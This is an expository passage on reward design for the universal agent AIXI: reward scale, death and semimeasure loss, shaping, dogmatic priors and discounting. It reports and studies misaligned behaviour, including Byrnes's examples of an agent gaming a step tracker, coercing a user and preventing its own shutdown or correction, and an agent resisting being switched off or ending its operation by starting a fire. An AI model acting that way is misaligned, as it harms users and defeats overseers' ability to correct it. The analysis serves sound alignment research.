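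Rewarding only the designers' goal may not work best for a universal agent such as AIXI. AIXI has a perfect memory and plans to the end of its life, but it starts out ignorant of the world. Singh and colleagues quote the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who argued that an agent that fully understands the world does best if it simply maximizes its expected number of descendants. Without that understanding, it can do better if it also values steps such as eating.

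The same distinction applies to AIXI. If its starting belief were exactly the designers' own distribution $P$, then by definition no other reward could give higher expected fitness than $F$. AIXI instead starts from the universal prior, which takes no account of what the designers know about batteries. A reward for keeping the battery charged passes some of this knowledge on to the robot. A manual could do the same because, as Hutter noted, designers can present extra knowledge to AIXI as observations in its first few cycles.

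A manual has the advantage of leaving the goal unchanged. AIXI maximizes its reward, including any bonus, for as long as it lives, and a bonus that helps an unskilled agent may mislead it once it becomes skilled. If the bird could suddenly remember and plan perfectly, a long-neglected move would still give it more than six times as much reward as a worm. It would spend its life going around the corridors and eat mainly when a worm happened to be on the way. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) develops a method that adjusts the reward during the agent's life, which might let such a bonus shrink once the agent no longer needs it.

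### Where the comparison with animals breaks down

Pains differ in kind and location as well as in intensity. A burn feels different from a stubbed toe, and the location of the pain shows the sufferer which limb to move. AIXI can receive this information in its observations, but its reward contains only how bad the damage is. The closest counterpart of a pain is therefore an observation and a reward that arrive together. Even this assumes that an animal weighs all its pains and pleasures on a single scale. The rats on the electrified grid did accept pain in exchange for novelty, but this is weak evidence that their brains compute a total of pains and pleasures.

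People can also override pain. A patient who lets the dentist drill accepts a small pain to avoid a larger one, and AIXI would do the same, because it maximizes the expected sum of its rewards. It is harder to explain why people refuse an addictive drug that they expect to enjoy. The researcher Steven Byrnes offers an explanation in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He distinguishes the brain's reward function, which makes pain bad and eating good, from its value function, a learned estimate of how good a plan is. People choose plans by the learned estimate, which can disagree with the reward. AIXI calculates the expected sum exactly instead of learning an estimate of it, so designers cannot expect it to outgrow a bad reward as a person may.

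People with congenital insensitivity to pain can learn as well as anyone that fire burns, yet many of them repeatedly burn themselves, bite their tongues and damage their joints. Knowing about the danger does not replace pain, because nobody can watch their own hands and feet all day. AIXI does not have this weakness, because it takes account of its entire input in every cycle. Once it has learned that an empty battery shuts it down for good, a battery gauge that it only observes protects it as well as one that affects its reward. Until then, the gauge needs to affect its reward.

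The comparison with natural selection is most disputed where it concerns human goals. People use contraception, and some devote their lives to chess, though neither does much to help them reproduce. On a pessimistic reading, this is a warning to anyone who designs a reward. Natural selection shaped our ancestors' reward signals for reproductive success over hundreds of millions of years, yet humans, the first species able to understand that criterion, largely ignore it. Human designers have less time than natural selection had, and they are less consistent about what they want.

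On an optimistic reading, the reward worked as well as a reward can. No early animal could have understood reproductive success, so the reward had to come from things that predicted it. Singh and colleagues remark that sex is more directly related to evolutionary success than childhood play is, but both merely predict it. People still pursue sex, play and company, as their reward signals lead them to. Contraception made sex a poor predictor of offspring within a few generations, too quickly for selection to respond. Unlike selection, human designers can look ahead and change a reward when a new invention makes it obsolete.

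For AIXI, the pessimistic reading is more convincing. Contraception separates a reward from the result it used to predict, just as the cupboard separated the teacher's marks from clean dishes. An agent that plans as well as AIXI will probably find ways to separate the two before its designers do. More encouragingly, many people who could avoid having children choose to have them, presumably because children are themselves a source of pleasure. Designers can apply this by rewarding both the steps that usually lead to the goal and results that are hard to obtain without reaching it.

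### Rewards taken from the world

Sutton, who earlier proposed the reward hypothesis, and David Silver predict in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that a new generation of agents will reach superhuman ability by learning mainly from their own experience. These agents cannot depend on people to rate everything they do, so Silver and Sutton propose rewarding them with quantities that the world already supplies, such as profit, exam results, energy consumption, hunger and pain. Human opinions can still count if they describe a consequence. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* gives the example of how a cake tastes, which a judge can report only after eating it.

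A fixed signal such as profit would not let users direct the agent. Silver and Sutton therefore suggest, in a passage quoted by Byrnes, a neural network that selects and combines signals to suit each request. It might calculate the reward from heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken for a user who wants to get fitter, and from exam results for one who is learning Spanish. The user also reports how satisfied they are, and this feedback corrects the network. The plan combines an automatic measure of the task with a human teacher, who now judges the measure more than the work and spends much less time teaching.

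Byrnes agrees with the prediction but thinks the plan would fail. An agent rewarded for the user's fitness could force the user to exercise endlessly and prevent them from switching the agent off. If the reward counts steps recorded by a wearable tracker, the agent could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. In another post, *Foom & Doom 2*, he traces such failures to designers writing these reward functions in code rather than natural language. A person who hears "improve my fitness" knows that shaking the tracker would not do that.

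Rewarding the agent with the lowest of several scores gives some protection against the paint shaker. Suppose real training brings scores of 0.6 each for heart rate, sleep and steps, while shaking the tracker brings 0.5, 0.5 and 1. An agent rewarded with the average would shake the tracker, because shaking averages 0.67 and training 0.6. An agent rewarded with the lowest score would choose training, which brings 0.6 rather than 0.5. But this doesn't protect against forced exercise followed by forced sleep, which could raise all three scores.

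The user's feedback is meant to catch what the signals miss, and for today's agents it may well do so. Byrnes accepts that designers can repeatedly turn an agent off, change its reward and try again, and that this will keep producing impressive results for some time. He expects it to fail once an agent plans well enough to foresee the correction and prevent it. A universal agent would reach that point as soon as it had learned how its reward is produced. It would treat the user's satisfaction as one more cause of future reward, and would secure it by good work or by any easier means.

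A reader commenting on Byrnes's post suggests that developers may have to solve this problem anyway, because an agent that cheats on its reward may never become extremely capable. If so, the tools for preventing such cheating would exist by the time they were needed. This is plausible for tasks whose results developers can check, but much less plausible for a household that sees excellent fitness scores and has no other way to tell how they came about.

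Byrnes's deepest objection is that Silver and Sutton's list leaves out innate social drives. He believes that more than 95 per cent of people have these drives, which make kindness and fitting in with others feel good in themselves. An agent rewarded only by heart rates and exam results would lack them, and would treat people well only as long as doing so increased its reward. Something in the human reward function must produce these drives, and designers could try to copy it. Engineers can already imitate hunger with a battery gauge, but according to Byrnes, who is working on the question, nobody yet knows how the part of the brain that produces social drives works.

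## Setting the size, sign and frequency of rewards

A teacher could mark the robot's work from 0 to 1, from 0 to 100 or from −1 to 0, every minute or once a month. If the robot cannot die, all three scales lead to the same behaviour. Suppose the designers replace every reward $r_t$ with $a\,r_t+b$, where $a$ is positive. The value of a policy $\pi$ then becomes

$$V_{\text{new}}^{\pi}=a\,V^{\pi}+b\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma_t$$

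The last term is the same for every policy, so adding it does not change their order, and neither does multiplying by a positive number. In the earlier example, the robot earned 0.84 on a day of cleaning and 0.2 on a day at the charger. Multiplying these rewards by 100 gives 84 and 20, and subtracting 1 instead gives −0.16 and −0.8, so cleaning earns more in both cases. If the designers rescale the reward, they have to rescale all of it, because multiplying only the teacher's mark by 100 would make the battery level almost irrelevant.

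A robot that can die collects rewards only while it lives. If $S_t^{\pi}$ is the probability that it is still alive to receive the reward of step $t$, the formula changes to

$$V_{\text{new}}^{\pi}=a\,V^{\pi}+b\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma_t\,S_t^{\pi}$$

The sum is now the robot's expected discounted lifetime, which depends on what the robot does. A positive $b$ therefore rewards the robot for staying alive, and a negative $b$ penalizes it. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (Alexander and Hutter, 2021) illustrates this with a gambler who may walk away from a slot machine. He should never leave a machine that always pays between 0 and 1 dollars, and should immediately leave one that always pays between −1 and 0. Multiplying by $a$ is still harmless, but the designers have to get the position of zero right.

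### Missing probability as death

AIXI behaves like the gambler even if nobody has told it that it can die. The cause is the semimeasure loss, the probability missing from its predictions. After a history $h$ and an action $a$, this loss is

$$L_\nu(h,a)=1-\sum_{e}\nu(e\mid h,a)$$

where $e$ runs over all possible pairs of an observation and a reward. If an environment gives probability 0.7 to a clean floor and 0.2 to a dirty one, and allows nothing else, the loss is 0.1.

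Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved that this loss has the same effect as a chance of death. For any environment with missing probability, they built a second one that assigns the missing probability to a special "death" input, so that the probabilities add up to one. The death input carries a reward of 0 and repeats forever. Every policy has the same value in both environments, because the added histories contribute only zeros to the sum. An agent that maximizes value therefore acts as if death had a reward of 0, although nothing in its definition assigns death a reward.

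Two more theorems describe an agent that knows its environment. If no reward is negative and at least one action has a positive value, the agent never takes an action that is certain to kill it immediately. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action as soon as one is available. This is because death has a value of 0, which is the lowest possible value when rewards range from 0 to 1 and the highest when they range from −1 to 0.

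Most scales a teacher would consider lie between these extremes. Suppose the robot has 30 days to live and does not discount future rewards. For the first ten days it is clumsy and gets −0.6 a day, and for the remaining twenty it does decent work and gets 0.2 a day. The total is −2, so a robot that foresees this prefers to destroy itself by driving down the stairs on the first morning. If the teacher adds 1 to every mark, the total becomes 28. Negative marks during early training can thus give a useful robot a negative total. Zero should therefore mark the point below which the designers would rather have no robot than this one.

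Positive rewards also have a drawback, because a robot that loses reward by dying has a reason to resist being switched off. Martin and colleagues suggested using negative rewards as a safety device, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became capable enough, instead of improving itself further. They admitted that a suicidal agent is itself dangerous and that giving it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself would be hard. The proposal also conflicts with getting any work done, since a robot that can easily reach its off switch will press it on the first day. If the switch is out of reach, the robot has a reason to find another way to end its operation, such as provoking its owners or starting a fire.

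### Surviving makes the agent overconfident

AIXI has to learn how dangerous its environment is, but it can never observe its own death. Suppose that a robot running AIXI charges once a day through a frayed lead, with a one-in-ten chance of being destroyed each time. It starts by giving equal weight to this true environment and to one that is identical except that the lead is safe. Each day it survives multiplies the weight of the dangerous environment, relative to the safe one, by 0.9. After 22 days, the robot considers the safe environment about ten times as probable as the dangerous one. Only about one robot in ten survives that long, but every survivor puts the next day's risk at a little under 1 per cent when it is still 10 per cent.

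Martin and colleagues proved this in general. The weight of a risky environment relative to its safe counterpart never rises, and it falls whenever the agent survives a risk. Along the path that AIXI follows, its estimate of the chance of death tends to zero, whatever the true chance is. The result does not extend to actions that AIXI avoids. A robot that stays away from the stairs gathers no evidence about them and may keep believing that a fall would kill it.

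A scale that makes death the worst outcome therefore protects the robot much better from hazards it has always avoided than from those it meets every day. For a daily hazard, the designers need a warning that comes before the disaster. They could lower the reward whenever the lead sparks, since the robot can learn from a spark.

### A dangerous action that pays double

Wyeth and Hutter give a small example that they call the perilous environment. Action 1 always pays 1. Action 2 pays 2, but each time the agent chooses it, the environment ends with probability one half before paying. The discount weights are $2^{-t}$. An agent that always takes action 1 gets

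$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}2^{-t}\cdot 1=1$$

An agent that always takes action 2 receives the reward of step $t$ only if it has survived $t$ risks, which has probability $2^{-t}$:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}2^{-t}\cdot 2^{-t}\cdot 2=\frac{2}{3}$$

The agent avoids the risk. Subtracting 2 from both rewards makes them −1 and 0. Always taking action 1 is then worth −1 and always taking action 2 is worth 0, so the agent takes the risk.

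This reversal can happen without negative rewards. With $c$ subtracted, the safe policy is worth $1-c$ and the risky one $(2-c)/3$, and the two are equal at $c=1/2$. At $c=0.6$, the rewards are 0.4 and 1.4, and the agent prefers the risky policy because it is worth about 0.47, while the safe one is worth 0.4. Non-negative rewards keep an agent from choosing certain death when an alternative has positive value, but they do not stop it from risking death for a large enough gain.

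All this depends on reading the missing probability as death. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability and death tend to coincide, since a program in the mixture may stop for reasons unrelated to the agent's death. They propose reading the missing probability as ignorance instead. On this reading, a program that stops has made no prediction about what comes next, so any continuation is possible. The agent then considers every way of distributing the missing probability over continuations and values each policy by the worst of them. It calculates this value with the Choquet integral, a form of averaging that still works when probabilities do not add up to one.

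In the perilous environment, the worst continuation is a reward of 1 forever, because no lower reward exists there. The risky policy is sure of at least 1 in every step and gets an extra 1 in each step it survives, so its value is 1 + 1/3 = 4/3. Under this reading, the agent takes the risk. Another option is to scale up the remaining probabilities until they add up to one, as Solomonoff did, which removes the danger from the agent's calculations. Each cell in the table gives the value of always taking action 1, followed by the value of always taking action 2.

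| Treatment of the missing probability | Rewards 1 and 2 | Rewards −1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 and 2/3 (safe) | −1 and 0 (risky) |
| Ignorance, valued by the worst case | 1 and 4/3 (risky) | −1 and −2/3 (risky) |
| Remaining probabilities scaled up to one | 1 and 2 (risky) | −1 and 0 (risky) |

If the agent treats the gap as ignorance, adding a constant to all rewards no longer changes its choice. The designers instead set its caution through the lowest reward they list as possible. If they add a reward of 0 to the list, the worst continuation becomes a reward of 0 forever, even if the environment never gives that reward. The risky policy's value falls back to 2/3, and the agent chooses the safe policy. Subtracting 2 from all three rewards gives values of −1 for the safe policy and −4/3 for the risky one, so the agent still chooses the safe policy.

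Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst. One advantage of the method is that a program can approximate the resulting value from below, which is not possible in general for the usual value once rewards can be negative. Designers don't have to choose between the two readings if no reward is negative and 0 is a possible reward, because both readings then give the same values. A scale from 0 to 1 meets both conditions.

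### Punishments

Some designers will still want to punish. A teacher can turn marks from 0 to 1 into marks from −1 to 0 either by subtracting 1 or by reversing the sign. Subtracting 1 leaves good work ahead of bad work. Reversing the sign turns praise into blame, and an agent that had been cleaning the floor would start to dirty it. Alexander and Hutter used this reversal to study agents whose rewards run from −1 to 1. For every environment $\mu$ they define a mirror image $\bar\mu$ that pays $-r$ wherever $\mu$ pays $r$, and for every agent $\pi$ a mirror image $\bar\pi$ that treats punishments as rewards and rewards as punishments. Their totals are opposite:

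$$V_{\bar\mu}^{\bar\pi}=-V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

They apply this to Shane Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, which adds up an agent's value in all computable environments, weighting each environment $\mu$ by $2^{-K(\mu)}$. When rewards cannot be negative, an agent that repeats one action forever and ignores its rewards can get a positive score through luck. Alexander and Hutter showed how to modify any universal machine so that an environment and its mirror image always have the same complexity, by starting every program with a keyword that sets whether positive numbers stand for rewards or punishments. Good luck in one environment then cancels equally bad luck in its mirror image, so an agent that ignores its rewards scores exactly 0.

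This gives zero a sensible meaning for a robot that can be punished. With such a machine, the robot at first expects an average reward of zero from any fixed sequence of actions, the same as it expects from death. A policy that responds to rewards can do better than zero, so the robot has some reason to stay alive even before its first reward. That reason is weak, though, and a run of early punishments could outweigh it.

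### Rewarding the win or the pieces

The scale has little effect on learning if the agent almost never receives a reward. In Hutter's chess example, a loss gives a reward of −1 and all rewards come at the end of the game. Hutter expected AIXI to lose every game at first and to make many illegal moves. If an illegal move loses the game immediately, AIXI quickly learns which moves are legal. It then learns to recognize lost positions and the positions that lead to them, so it holds out for longer. Lasting 20, 30 or 40 moves against a master is already an achievement. Eventually it wins a game by luck, or guesses from the symmetry of the rules that checkmating the opponent will be good.

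A negative reward for losing gives an agent that discounts future rewards a reason to practise defence, because the agent gains by postponing the loss. If the reward were 0 for a loss and 1 for a win, an agent in a hopeless position would gain nothing by holding out.

Designers who find this too slow may also want to reward the agent for leading in material. Suppose it receives 1 for winning, plus 0.01 after every move for each pawn's worth of material by which it leads. Chess players commonly count a queen as nine pawns, so an extra queen brings the agent 0.09 a move. If it can checkmate now or shuffle its pieces safely for another 50 moves, it receives 4.5 for shuffling, compared with 1 for checkmate. Like the robot that left the kitchen half clean, the agent has a reason not to use its advantage, because it is rewarded for holding it.

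Hutter's advice to reward about the better half of the agent's attempts applies to chess moves as well, with a standard that rises as the agent improves. If a yes-or-no reward is positive with probability $p$, it carries on average

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. At $p=1/2$ this is 1 bit, and at $p=0.01$ about 0.08. A hundred rewards then carry 100 bits in one case and about 8 in the other. These figures are upper limits on what the agent can learn about its task, since a teacher who tossed a coin would also send 1 bit each time and teach nothing.

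The agent can also exploit a rising standard. Suppose the teacher gives a reward of 1 whenever the robot's work is better than its median over the last ten days. A robot that improves by the smallest noticeable amount every day earns 1 every day, while one that reaches its best on the first morning soon stops earning anything. AIXI would therefore spread its improvement over its whole life. The teacher can avoid this by basing rewards on a fixed standard and sending the comparison with past work as an observation, which informs the agent equally well.

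### One right answer in a million

Hutter's OnlyOne environment shows how badly rare rewards can slow learning. Out of very many possible actions, a single complicated one gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0. No agent that starts without knowing the right action, including AIXI, can do better than trying one after another. For example, a lock with 20 switches, each up or down, has 1,048,576 settings, so an unlucky agent fails 1,048,575 times. The number of failures grows like $2^{K(\mu)}$, so each further switch doubles it.

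Information from other sources shrinks the problem at the same rate. If a manual gives the position of 15 switches, only 32 settings remain, so the agent fails at most 31 times. The designers could also give a reward of 1/20 for every switch in the right position. The agent would then change one switch at a time, watch whether its reward rises or falls, and open the lock within 21 attempts. This works because each switch that earns a reward brings the agent closer to opening the lock. In chess, a reward for each piece sometimes leads the agent away from winning, as when it can win only by giving up its queen.

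### Guidance that leaves the goal unchanged

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a way to add guiding rewards without changing which policy is best, known as potential-based shaping. The designers choose a potential $\Phi(h)$, a bounded number that estimates how promising a history is. The agent then receives its ordinary reward plus a bonus for changes in the potential. For a general discount function with positive weights, the right bonus is

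$$F_t=\frac{\gamma_{t+1}}{\gamma_t}\,\Phi(h_{1:t})-\Phi(h_{1:t-1})$$

Multiplying by $\gamma_t$ and adding up the first $n$ steps gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\gamma_t F_t=\gamma_{n+1}\,\Phi(h_{1:n})-\gamma_1\,\Phi(h_0)$$

where $h_0$ is the empty history, since the potentials in between cancel. Because the weights have a finite sum, $\gamma_{n+1}$ tends to zero, and with it the first term on the right. What remains is $-\gamma_1\Phi(h_0)$, the same for every policy, so the order of the policies does not change.

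If each weight is a fixed fraction of the one before, the ratio $\gamma_{t+1}/\gamma_t$ is constant, which gives the original rule. With weights of $1/(t(t+1))$, the ratio is $t/(t+2)$, which rises from 1/3 on the first day to 5/6 on the tenth, so the designers have to change the bonus over time.

Suppose the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the potential is the fraction of the kitchen that is clean. A robot that cleans half the kitchen on the first day gets a bonus of 0.25. If it then stops, it gets 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25 on every later day, so the discounted total is 0.125 − 0.125 = 0. If it cleans the other half on the second day, its bonuses are 0.25, 0, and then −0.5 for each day the kitchen stays clean, and the total is again 0. The robot gets the bonus early, when it needs guidance, and later penalties cancel it.

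This depends on the robot receiving the later rewards. If the rewards stop after step $T$, the robot keeps $\gamma_{T+1}\Phi(h_{1:T})$, which depends on what it did. Suppose an agent plays a single game of chess without discounting, and each pawn's worth of lead adds 0.1 to the potential. Starting from a level position, if it gives up its queen and checkmates with level material, it gets 1 for the win and no net bonus. If it reaches a lead of 14 pawns and then stalemates its opponent, it gets 0 for the draw and 1.4 in bonuses, so it prefers the draw. The designers can fix this by giving every finished game a potential of 0, so that the last move subtracts the 1.4.

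Death allows no such repair, because nobody can send a dead agent a final payment. With semimeasure loss the expected total of the bonuses is

$$-\gamma_1\Phi(h_0)+\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma_{t+1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(h_{1:t})\,L(h_{1:t},a_{t+1})\big]$$

where the expectation counts only histories in which the agent is still alive after step $t$. A positive potential makes dying more attractive, since death cancels the repayment. The perilous environment gives a drastic case. Let the potential be 4 at all times, which offers no guidance whatsoever. The bonus is then 4/2 − 4 = −2 in every step, exactly the shift that made the agent take the risk.

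Designers can keep the potential at or below zero so that any error is on the side of caution. For the battery, the potential could be minus the missing charge. The bonuses then never make death more attractive, and the robot is penalized more for dying with an empty battery than with a full one.

AIXI must also learn that the bonuses follow this rule. Until it does, it may expect a bonus without the later deduction that offsets it, and pursue the bonus for its own sake. Once it knows the rule, the bonuses no longer influence a robot that cannot die, unlike the worm-hunting bird's curiosity bonus.

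### Priors that no reward can correct

Even well-scaled and frequent rewards cannot help an agent whose prior keeps it from ever earning them. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter showed how to construct the dogmatic prior for any computable policy, however poor. They start from an ordinary universal mixture $\xi$ and add an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ until the agent first departs from the policy, and then pays 0 forever. The new prior is

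$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

While the agent obeys, $\nu$ and $\xi$ make the same predictions, so no observation or reward can shift the weight between them. The share of the weight on $\nu$ stays at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ however long the agent obeys. Disobeying can earn reward only if $\xi$ is right, so it is worth at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, on a scale where a reward of 1 forever is worth 1.

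With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the agent is 99 per cent sure that disobedience leads to ruin, and no departure is worth more than 0.0099. If the policy is to stand at the charger, where the battery alone brings a reward of 0.2 a day, the robot never leaves. Offering it a reward of 1 for cleaning does not help, because the 0.0099 limit already assumes the best possible reward. Reducing the reward for obedience can help, because Leike and Hutter's proof holds only while the expected value of the policy is above $\varepsilon$. If the charger gave no reward, the value the robot expected from staying would fall with each unrewarded day, until leaving could be worthwhile.

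They also found a prior that makes AIXI indifferent. If the agent has a fixed lifetime of $m$ cycles, some universal machine scrambles the effects of its actions so that every policy has the same value. This machine has no program of $m$ bits or fewer, and the indifference is no longer guaranteed if the designers extend the agent's life. The indifferent prior is therefore easier to dismiss as artificial than the dogmatic one, which for a suitable $\varepsilon$ can keep the value the agent achieves within any chosen margin of a given policy's value in every environment.

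Alexander and Hutter offered their symmetric machines as a partial answer to what makes a good universal machine, but symmetry does not rule out dogmatism. Suppose rewards run from −1 to 1 and the prior predicts −1 forever if the robot moves. A symmetric machine must give equal weight to the mirror-image prediction of 1 forever. If the policy is to stand still whatever happens, the robot never learns which prediction is right, and together they make moving worth about 0. A robot that earns 0.2 at the charger still stays there, but one that receives −0.1 for idleness leaves at once. On such a machine, a small punishment can therefore make the robot move when no positive reward would.

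Leike and Hutter suggest making the agent explore more than its prior recommends, which is a more general remedy. An exploring robot would eventually leave the charger and find that the threat was empty. But some threats are real. Hutter described a pair of environments in which the first action leads to a reward of either 1 forever or 0 forever, and the right action in one environment is wrong in the other. A robot that explores there learns which environment it is in after one step, but half the time it is already stuck with a reward of 0.

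## How much later rewards should count

A robot that leaves its charger to explore gives up reward now for a chance of more later. Whether it should do so depends on the discount function, which gives the reward at time $t$ a weight $\gamma_t$. The weights only have to be non-negative and have a finite sum, so the designers have a lot of freedom. Some choices produce a robot that considers only the next few months, while others produce one that would neglect a kitchen for centuries to get more reward later.

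### Measuring how far ahead an agent looks

Let $\Gamma_t=\gamma_t+\gamma_{t+1}+\cdots$ be the weight that remains at step $t$. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, defined the effective horizon as the smallest number of steps after which at most half of that weight is left:

$$h_t=\min\{h\ge 0:\ \Gamma_{t+h}\le\tfrac12\,\Gamma_t\}$$

The effective horizon is roughly the longest time without reward that the agent would accept in order to double its reward for good. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 0.5 a day and could instead go without reward for $h$ days and then receive 1 a day forever. Continuing as before is worth $\tfrac12\Gamma_t$ and switching is worth $\Gamma_{t+h}$, so the two are equal when $h$ is the effective horizon.

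### Lifetimes, windows and constant rates

A fixed lifetime suits designers who know exactly how long the robot will run. They rarely know this because, as Hutter pointed out, how long people run a system often depends on how well it performs. A fixed lifetime also makes the agent indifferent between early and late rewards, and its horizon shrinks with age, so on its last day the robot has no reason to charge its battery.

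The usual alternative is geometric discounting, with weights $\gamma^t$ for a constant $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. It is right if the robot has the same chance $\gamma$ of surviving each step whatever it does, and the designers want as much total reward as possible before it breaks down. The horizon is $\ln 2/\ln(1/\gamma)$ at every age, or about 69 steps for $\gamma=0.99$.

A constant horizon is easy to understand, but for any such horizon, some task needs a longer one. Looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but far too little for chess. The horizon's duration also depends on the length of a step. If engineers shorten the robot's cycle from a day to a minute and leave $\gamma$ at 0.99, its horizon drops from 69 days to 69 minutes. To keep the old horizon, they would have to raise $\gamma$ to about 0.999993.

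Many chess programs use a moving window. They look a fixed number of moves ahead and then estimate how good the final position is, which keeps the search manageable. An agent with a window of 100 steps maximizes its average reward over the next 100 steps. But the window moves forward with each step, so the agent may abandon a good plan even if nothing unexpected has happened. A discount function avoids this, because the reward of step $t$ has the weight $\gamma_t$ no matter when the agent plans.

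### Horizons that grow with age

Power discounting uses weights of $t^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ greater than 1. A convenient variant of $1/t^2$ is $1/(t(t+1))$, whose weights from step $t$ onward sum to exactly $1/t$. This sum halves by step $2t$, so the horizon equals the agent's age. The horizon doesn't depend on the length of a step, so a 100-day-old robot looks 100 days ahead whether it counts in days or minutes.

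Hutter advocated quadratic discounting because it needs no time scale chosen in advance. He also saw a parallel in people, who he thought seldom plan further ahead than the number of years they have already lived. The parallel fits a 20-year-old choosing a career, but not an 80-year-old, who does not plan for another 80 years. Most people probably plan further ahead as they approach middle age and less far after it, because they know that their lives are limited.

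The designers still have to choose the exponent, and the horizon is very sensitive to it:

$$h_t\approx\left(2^{1/(\alpha-1)}-1\right)t$$

For $\alpha=2$ this gives $t$, for $\alpha=1.5$ it gives $3t$, and for $\alpha=1.1$ it gives $1{,}023\,t$.

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter also measured an agent's farsightedness by the step at which a single reward counts half as much as one received now. Under power discounting, this is step $2^{1/\alpha}t$. For a 100-day-old robot with $\alpha=1.1$, that is only 88 days ahead, while the effective horizon is about 102,000 days. The figures differ because each distant day has little weight, but there are so many that together they outweigh the near future. The two measures agree under geometric discounting, so a designer used to it could easily underestimate how farsighted a power discount makes an agent.

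Weights of $1/t$ would have an infinite sum. Near-harmonic discounting keeps the sum finite by using weights that shrink slightly faster, such as $1/(t\ln^2 t)$ from the second step on. Its horizon grows roughly like $t^2$.

### The universal discount

In the same text, dated 2003 and published in 2007, Hutter preferred weights of $2^{-K(t)}$, where $K(t)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the number $t$. These weights give the longest horizon possible for weights that have a finite sum and that a program can approximate from below, and this horizon grows faster than any computable function.

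For example, the step number $2^{2^{16}}$ has more than 19,000 digits, but a very short program prints it, so a reward at that step keeps a noticeable weight. Rewards at almost all other steps of that size have practically none. However far ahead the agent looks, some later step numbers have short descriptions, and those steps hold much of the remaining weight.

The weights therefore do not fall steadily. On an ordinary universal machine, a reward on day 1,048,576, which is $2^{20}$, counts for more than the same reward on most of the 500,000 days before it. If the robot could choose when to finish a job, it might delay it until a day with a simple number. No household would want this, and the arguments for long horizons do not support it.

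The universal discount also depends on the choice of universal machine, because designers can choose a machine on which almost any numbers they like have short programs. Over a robot's first 10,000 days, this choice could determine the weights nearly completely. Having no built-in time scale helps only over times much longer than a robot's life.

### What each robot would give up

The table gives the effective horizon in steps at two ages.

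| Discount | Weight of step $t$ | Age 100 | Age 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime of 20,000 steps | 1 until step 20,000, then 0 | 9,951 | 5,001 |
| Moving window of 100 steps | 1 for the next 100 steps, then 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Geometric | $0.99^t$ | 69 | 69 |
| Quadratic | $1/(t(t+1))$ | 100 | 10,000 |
| Power | $t^{-1.1}$ | about 102,000 | about 10.2 million |
| Near-harmonic | $1/(t\ln^2 t)$ | about 10,000 | about 100 million |
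| Universal | $2^{-K(t)}$ | depends on the machine | depends on the machine; outgrows every computable function |

Suppose one step is a day and the robot earns 0.5 a day for cleaning. It could stop cleaning and rebuild the kitchen, after which it would earn 1 a day forever. The geometric robot would accept up to 69 days of rebuilding at any age. The quadratic robot would accept up to 100 days when it is 100 days old and up to 27 years when it is 10,000 days old. With weights of $t^{-1.1}$, a 100-day-old robot would accept up to 280 years. The near-harmonic robot would accept only 27 years at that age, but after the age of about 1,000 days it would accept a longer rebuild than the robot with weights of $t^{-1.1}$.

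The discount also determines whether the robot gives up some reward now for small gains later. Sorting the cupboards might lower its reward by 0.8 today and raise it by 0.004 on every later day. Those gains are worth 0.004 × 99 = 0.396 in today's reward to the geometric robot, so it never sorts the cupboards. For the quadratic robot, they are worth 0.004 times its age in days, which exceeds 0.8 after day 200. It still waits until about day 400, because before then a day's delay reduces the weighted loss by more than the missed day of gains is worth.

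For a household robot, a geometric discount with a well-chosen rate seems most sensible, because the owners know roughly how long they are willing to wait. A rate of $\gamma=0.999$, for example, gives a horizon of 693 days. Discounts with growing horizons suit a designer who doesn't know what the agent will be used for, as Hutter didn't when he defined a universal agent.

### Exchanging discount for reward

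The discount matters less than the table suggests if the designers also control the rewards. The agent's value depends only on the products $\gamma_t r_t$. If an agent has weights $\gamma_t$ and its designers want it to behave as if it had weights $\gamma'_t$, they can replace each reward by

$$r'_t=c\,\frac{\gamma'_t}{\gamma_t}\,r_t$$

where $c$ is any positive constant. As long as rewards must stay below some maximum, this works in only one direction. A farsighted agent can receive smaller and smaller rewards and behave like a shortsighted one. To make an agent with weights of $0.99^t$ behave like a quadratic one, the teacher would have to pay up to 134 for a perfect day on day 2,000 and 1.4 million on day 3,000, taking $c=1$.

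Hutter preferred the universal discount because of this asymmetry. For every computable discount function $\gamma'_t$, there is a constant $c$ such that $c\,\gamma'_t$ stays below the universal discount $2^{-K(t)}$ at every step. Designers could therefore build one agent with the universal discount and get any shorter-sighted behaviour by adjusting the rewards.

The quadratic discount can replace the universal one, whose weights nobody can compute. The teacher could make a quadratic robot act as if its weights were $0.99^t$ by changing the reward for a perfect day over time, from 1 around day 200 to 0.008 on day 1,000 and about 0.0000014 on day 2,000. A discount function is part of the agent's definition, but the robot would have to learn from experience that its rewards will shrink. In its first 200 days it would see them rise, and it might plan for a future in which they keep rising. The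 method also works only while the teacher controls the rewards, whereas a discount function keeps its effect even if someone else starts sending them.

*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) discusses a way to do without a discount function. Legg and Hutter used this approach in 2007 to define their measure of intelligence. It allows only environments whose rewards add up to at most 1 over the agent's life. The total is then finite without any weights, and each environment determines its own time preference. One environment may give rewards of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, while another gives nothing until day 10,000 and then gives 1.

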